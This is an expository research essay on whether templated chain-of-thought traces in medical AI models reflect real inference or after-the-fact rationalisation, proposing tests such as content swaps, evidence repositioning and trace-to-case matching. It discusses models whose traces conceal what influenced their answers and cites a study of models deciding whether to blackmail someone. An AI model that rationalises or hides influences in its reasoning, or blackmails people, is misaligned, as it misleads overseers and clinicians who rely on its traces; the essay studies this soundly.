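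The last experiment used mathematics problems with no hints during training. When Jia and colleagues added wrong hints afterwards, the model followed them about as often after either kind of training. As ordinary training progressed, the traces mentioned the hints less and less. With the altered updates, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint referred to it at least implicitly, and accuracy on normal problems was no lower. The altered updates therefore made the traces more likely to disclose what influenced the models' answers, but mostly did not reduce that influence.

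These measures can still miss rationalisation inside the trace. Suppose a model settles on dissection while reading the notes, writes "this looks like dissection" in its first line, fills in the exclusions to match, and copies its final answer from that first line. A reader could predict the answer from the trace, the notes would not improve that prediction, and changing the first line would change the answer. The trace would meet all three requirements even though the exclusions had no effect on the answer. To detect this, researchers have to test individual steps, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most existing methods evaluate the whole response.

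## How could a fixed template be tested for rationalisation?

A fixed template makes individual steps easy to study because each one is in the same place in every trace. Researchers can alter the line of exclusions in a thousand cases and see how often the diagnosis changes. But this regularity also distorts the usual tests.

Grading the completed template can't replace those tests. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

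### How a template distorts the usual tests

Much of a template's wording is the same in every case. The seven-step chest X-ray traces in *Step-CoT* (2026) are an extreme example. A language model filled them in from radiology reports, with instructions to copy each step's name, question and answer options word for word. A student model can learn to predict this text without using the image, so any score averaged over all the tokens will partly reflect the fixed wording. Suppose 80 of a trace's 100 tokens are fixed wording and 20 describe the patient. If seeing the answer reduces entropy by 1 bit per token in the description and not at all elsewhere, the average reduction is only 0.2 bits per token.

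One remedy is to score only the tokens that depend on the case. Headings are easy to exclude, but stock phrases within the steps are harder to spot. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a way to find them by pairing each input with the output from a different example. After this shuffle, a model can still predict the boilerplate but not the tokens that depend on the input.

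Deleting a step causes a different problem. A model fine-tuned only on twelve-step traces may change its answer just because an eleven-step trace is unfamiliar. *LIFT* (2025) warns that an unnatural step can change the later steps and the answer, and suggests that cutting the trace from that point on reduces the problem. Truncation helps less with a template, since a trace that stops at step six is also unfamiliar.

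Artificial edits can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied traces in which models decided whether to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail, or sentences borrowed from other traces, barely changed the decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Someone testing a template could therefore keep all twelve steps, have the model write one of them many times, and choose a version with the content the test requires.

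The last line is a problem because it usually states the answer. The standard format in *OpenMedReason* (2026), for instance, ends by linking the evidence to the selected answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* shows how much such an ending can matter. Corrupting the final third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. With the sentence that stated the answer removed, the same corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. In another experiment, the model read solutions with correct or corrupted working and a right or wrong last line. Its accuracy was:

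| Working | Right answer in last line | Wrong answer in last line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

A researcher who altered a whole templated trace, including its conclusion, might therefore think the reasoning determined the answer when the model had only copied the last line. The effect nearly disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters, but the chest X-ray models Berger and colleagues trained had only 3 or 4 billion.

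Removing the answer line also needs care. Phi-3-mini, a small model, reversed the sign of 58 out of 100 answers when the filler sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the line. A more neutral sentence worked much better. The answer may also appear earlier in the trace, so one of the tests in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removes every mention of it.

### Training four versions of one model

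These precautions help to show whether a model rationalises, but not whether the template is to blame. For that, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same cases, with the same teacher, in four formats:

- a fixed template;
- the same steps in an order that varies between cases;
- free reasoning;
- the answer alone.

The first two formats would contain the same sentences, so a difference between the copies trained on them would come from fixing the order. Comparing the varied-order copy with the free-reasoning copy would show the effect of prescribing the steps. The copy trained on answers alone would show how well the model could do without a trace.

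No published study appears to make the whole comparison. Berger and colleagues came closest with their X-ray formats, but they did not include a varied-order version or test whether the labels depended on the traces.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, supply part of what is missing, for logic problems. They trained three models on labels alone, on labels with worked steps, or on labels with worked steps plus reordered copies. Average accuracy on three tests, in per cent, was:

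| Model | Labels alone | With steps | With steps and reordered copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

The reordered copies added about 60% more examples, which could explain the small gains in the last column. The experiment also had no free-reasoning version, and the teacher had access to the labels when it wrote the steps.

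Their reordering method would suit a medical template. They recorded which earlier steps each step used, then allowed only orders that put each step after the steps it depended on. Random orders that ignored these dependencies mostly lowered accuracy, by up to 7.6 points. Suppose an X-ray template has separate steps for the lungs, heart, bones and medical devices, followed by a conclusion. The first four steps can go in any order before the conclusion, so 24 of the 120 possible orders are valid.

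The teacher in the four-way comparison should not see the answers, because otherwise every format might teach rationalisation. The researchers could keep only the cases that the teacher got right in all three trace formats, and match the traces for length. They would also need to train each version several times, since two runs on the same data can differ. The answers-only version could serve only as a baseline, because Twist and colleagues found that training on answers alone can stop a model from writing traces at all.

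### Moving the evidence within a case

The first measurement would adapt the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, in which a distracting finding came early, late or not at all. In written cases, the researchers could move the finding within the text. Findings on an X-ray have no set order, so the researchers could instead choose images in which the distracting finding lies in an area that the template examines in step 2 or step 11.

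The useful measure is the difference in error rates between the early and late versions, because a model that weighs evidence sensibly should make about as many errors wherever the finding appears. *A rubric landscape* describes paired cases in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. Similar pairs would show whether the model uses that detail at all.

The second measurement would use cases where only the last step before the conclusion covers the decisive evidence. For example, that step might cover the area below the diaphragm, where the image shows free air, a sign of a perforated bowel. The researchers would force an answer after every step and look for cases where the early answer is wrong and the last step then reports the air. A model that infers its answer from the steps should change its diagnosis at that point, while one that has stopped considering alternatives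 may report the air and keep its diagnosis. An early correct answer would not reveal much, because the model has the whole image from the start and may have detected the air immediately.

The researchers would first have to check that the model can use the evidence. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, did this by digitally erasing the lesion from a medical image and making a matched edit elsewhere in another copy. They measured:

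evidence sensitivity = share of erased images answered "absent" or referred − share of control images answered "absent" or referred

Subtracting the control removes the effect of editing itself. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, and still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images where it was missing. If a model does not detect that the decisive finding is gone, we can't learn much about the model's trace from the position of that finding.

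Training on edited images is not a reliable fix for this. A small model that the team trained on them scored 0.76, but on 103 unedited pairs of colonoscopy images it did no better than the model it was built from. The trained model may have learned something specific to the edited images.

### Filling in another patient's findings

The third measurement is a content swap. In the case of the man with tearing chest pain, the researchers would keep his notes and the template's headings but replace the findings and exclusions with those of someone with a heart attack, who has equal blood pressures and an abnormal heart tracing. They would delete the conclusion and any mention of a diagnosis, then have the model finish the trace. As a control, they would do the same with the findings and exclusions of another patient with a dissection.

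If the model infers its diagnosis from these lines, the heart-attack lines should often change it and the other dissection patient's lines should not. The measure is therefore

swap effect = share of answers changed by a patient with a different diagnosis − share changed by a patient with the same diagnosis.

No published study seems to have done this with templated traces. Bhowal and colleagues changed single details in a model's reasoning, which is the nearest equivalent. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) changed the X-ray instead of the trace. They asked whether a finding was present and used another patient's image that either matched the original on that finding or did not.

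MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of the answers it had originally got right when the new image differed on the finding, and 23.9% when it matched, a swap effect of 29.6 points. For Mistral-Small-4, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers changed almost as often when the finding stayed the same. Without the matched-image control, the 15.0% might have been mistaken for a weak response to the evidence.

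A trace swap is harder to interpret than an image swap because the model still has the original notes. A careful doctor who found another patient's results on the form would disregard them, and a model that did the same would not necessarily be rationalising. Swapping traces between patients of the same age and sex, with similar complaints, would make the mismatch less obvious.

The borrowed text may also have too little effect because it is borrowed. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment, sentences taken from the same model's other traces left the next part of the text unchanged in 27.6% of cases, versus 11.4% for sentences generated on the spot. Hiding the patient's notes would force the model to use the borrowed findings, but that would show only that it can reach a diagnosis from them.

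### Does the trace vary with the case?

The fourth measurement is whether the text depends on the patient at all. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes "template collapse", in which a model writes fluent and varied reasoning that is effectively the same for every input. "Template" here means a pattern that develops during reinforcement learning, not a set of headings that a developer prescribes.

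They measure it with mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. For a case X and a trace Z,

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

H(Z) is how much the traces vary overall, and H(Z | X) is how much they vary when the case stays the same. Suppose a model sees four equally common cases and writes a different trace for each. H(Z) is 2 bits, H(Z | X) is zero, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the model instead picks one of the four traces at random each time, H(Z) is still 2 bits, so the traces look equally varied to a reader who sees only them. But H(Z | X) is now also 2 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

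Calculating this exactly for long texts is impractical, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. For a batch of cases and their traces, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each trace given each case, then count how often a trace is most probable given its own case. With 64 cases, random matching would succeed 1 time in 64, or 1.6%.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, its matching score fell before its performance did, while the traces for any one input stayed varied. Across runs, one version of their measure correlated with success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Some runs followed the required format almost perfectly even though their traces depended little on the input. Correctly filled headings in a medical template therefore wouldn't show that the traces depend on the input. But the study did not test fine-tuning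 on prescribed steps, so it doesn't show that such training makes traces depend less on the input.

A high score would not prove that the model inferred anything, because a trace can be easy to match to its case if it justifies a diagnosis by citing the patient's most striking finding, or merely repeats the patient's age. A stricter test would remove such identifying details and compare only patients with the same diagnosis. A model that settles on dissection and then recites the textbook signs would write much the same trace for every patient with dissection, so its traces would be hard to match to their cases.

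A low score would not prove the trace was useless, either. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined models that wrote meaningless filler before answering. Words decoded from a model's activations at the filler positions usually matched the example it was working on, while words decoded from a different example almost never did. The computation at those positions therefore carried information about the question, even though the text did not.

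### What the results might look like

Suppose three models have trained on the same template and all diagnose 80% of ordinary cases correctly. One infers its answers from the steps, another rationalises, and the third benefits only from the extra computation. All the numbers below are invented:

| Measurement | Working inference | Rationalisation | Added computation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
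| Accuracy with the trace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy without it | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a copy trained with dots in place of the steps | 51% | 79% | 79% |
| Errors matching a distracting finding, early and late | 11%, 10% | 26%, 13% | 11%, 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected just after the last step reports decisive evidence | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| Answers changed by findings from a different and from the same diagnosis | 66%, 9% | 10%, 8% | 9%, 8% |
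| Traces matched to the right patient among 64 with the same diagnosis | 75% | 20% | 2% |

If the swap used 200 correctly diagnosed cases, the model that infers would change 132 answers (66%) when given findings from a case with a different diagnosis and 18 (9%) when given findings from a case with the same diagnosis. Its swap effect is the difference, 57 percentage points, compared with 2 and 1 for the other models.

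A rationalising model answers almost as well without its trace, and a misleading detail harms it most when it comes first. A model that gains only computation from its trace answers worse without one, but dots work as well as sentences. Testing this requires a separate copy trained with dots, since a model that has never seen them may be unable to use them. The answers of a model that gains only computation may improve at any point in the trace, so they are not especially likely to change when the decisive evidence appears.

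Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found a result close to the first column in a much simpler task. Models tracked four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing the position of every letter after each swap in a fixed format. Xin replaced one line with a wrong but possible arrangement. Qwen3-14B's later lines and answer followed the altered arrangement 99.6% of the time. Without written steps, the model was at chance on problems with four or more swaps. A model can therefore do real inference in a fixed format, at least when the task requires written steps.

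The smallest Qwen3 model followed the alteration only 18% of the time, largely because it could not do the task. Counting only problems where its own steps had been right up to that point raised the figure to 44%. A weak medical model could likewise have a small swap effect because it can't work out what the new findings imply, and under the table this failure would look like rationalisation.

### Patterns that would remain ambiguous

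Real results would probably be harder to interpret. A model might do well without a trace and still have a large swap effect, as would often happen with easy cases. It could be settling on an answer early and then following whatever the template contains, or it could be reasoning from the findings in both conditions.

Even in a capable model, a small swap effect may mean that the model ignores its own steps or that it has detected that the findings belong to another patient. If a distracting finding does equal harm whether it appears early or late, the model may be rationalising from the most striking detail, or it may be weighing that detail sensibly but with poor medical knowledge.

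A model that scores poorly without a trace may only have lost the habit of answering directly, and the four-way comparison would help to explain such a result. If the copy trained on answers alone scored 79% and the templated copy scored 50% without its trace, the task would not require written steps, though the templated copy might have come to depend on them.

The content swap replaces all the template's lines together, so it also can't detect a model that decides in the first line. Replacing one line at a time, with text the model could have written itself, would show whether the exclusions had any effect. Even then, an average swap effect of 30 points might come from a model that infers its answer in some cases and rationalises in the rest.
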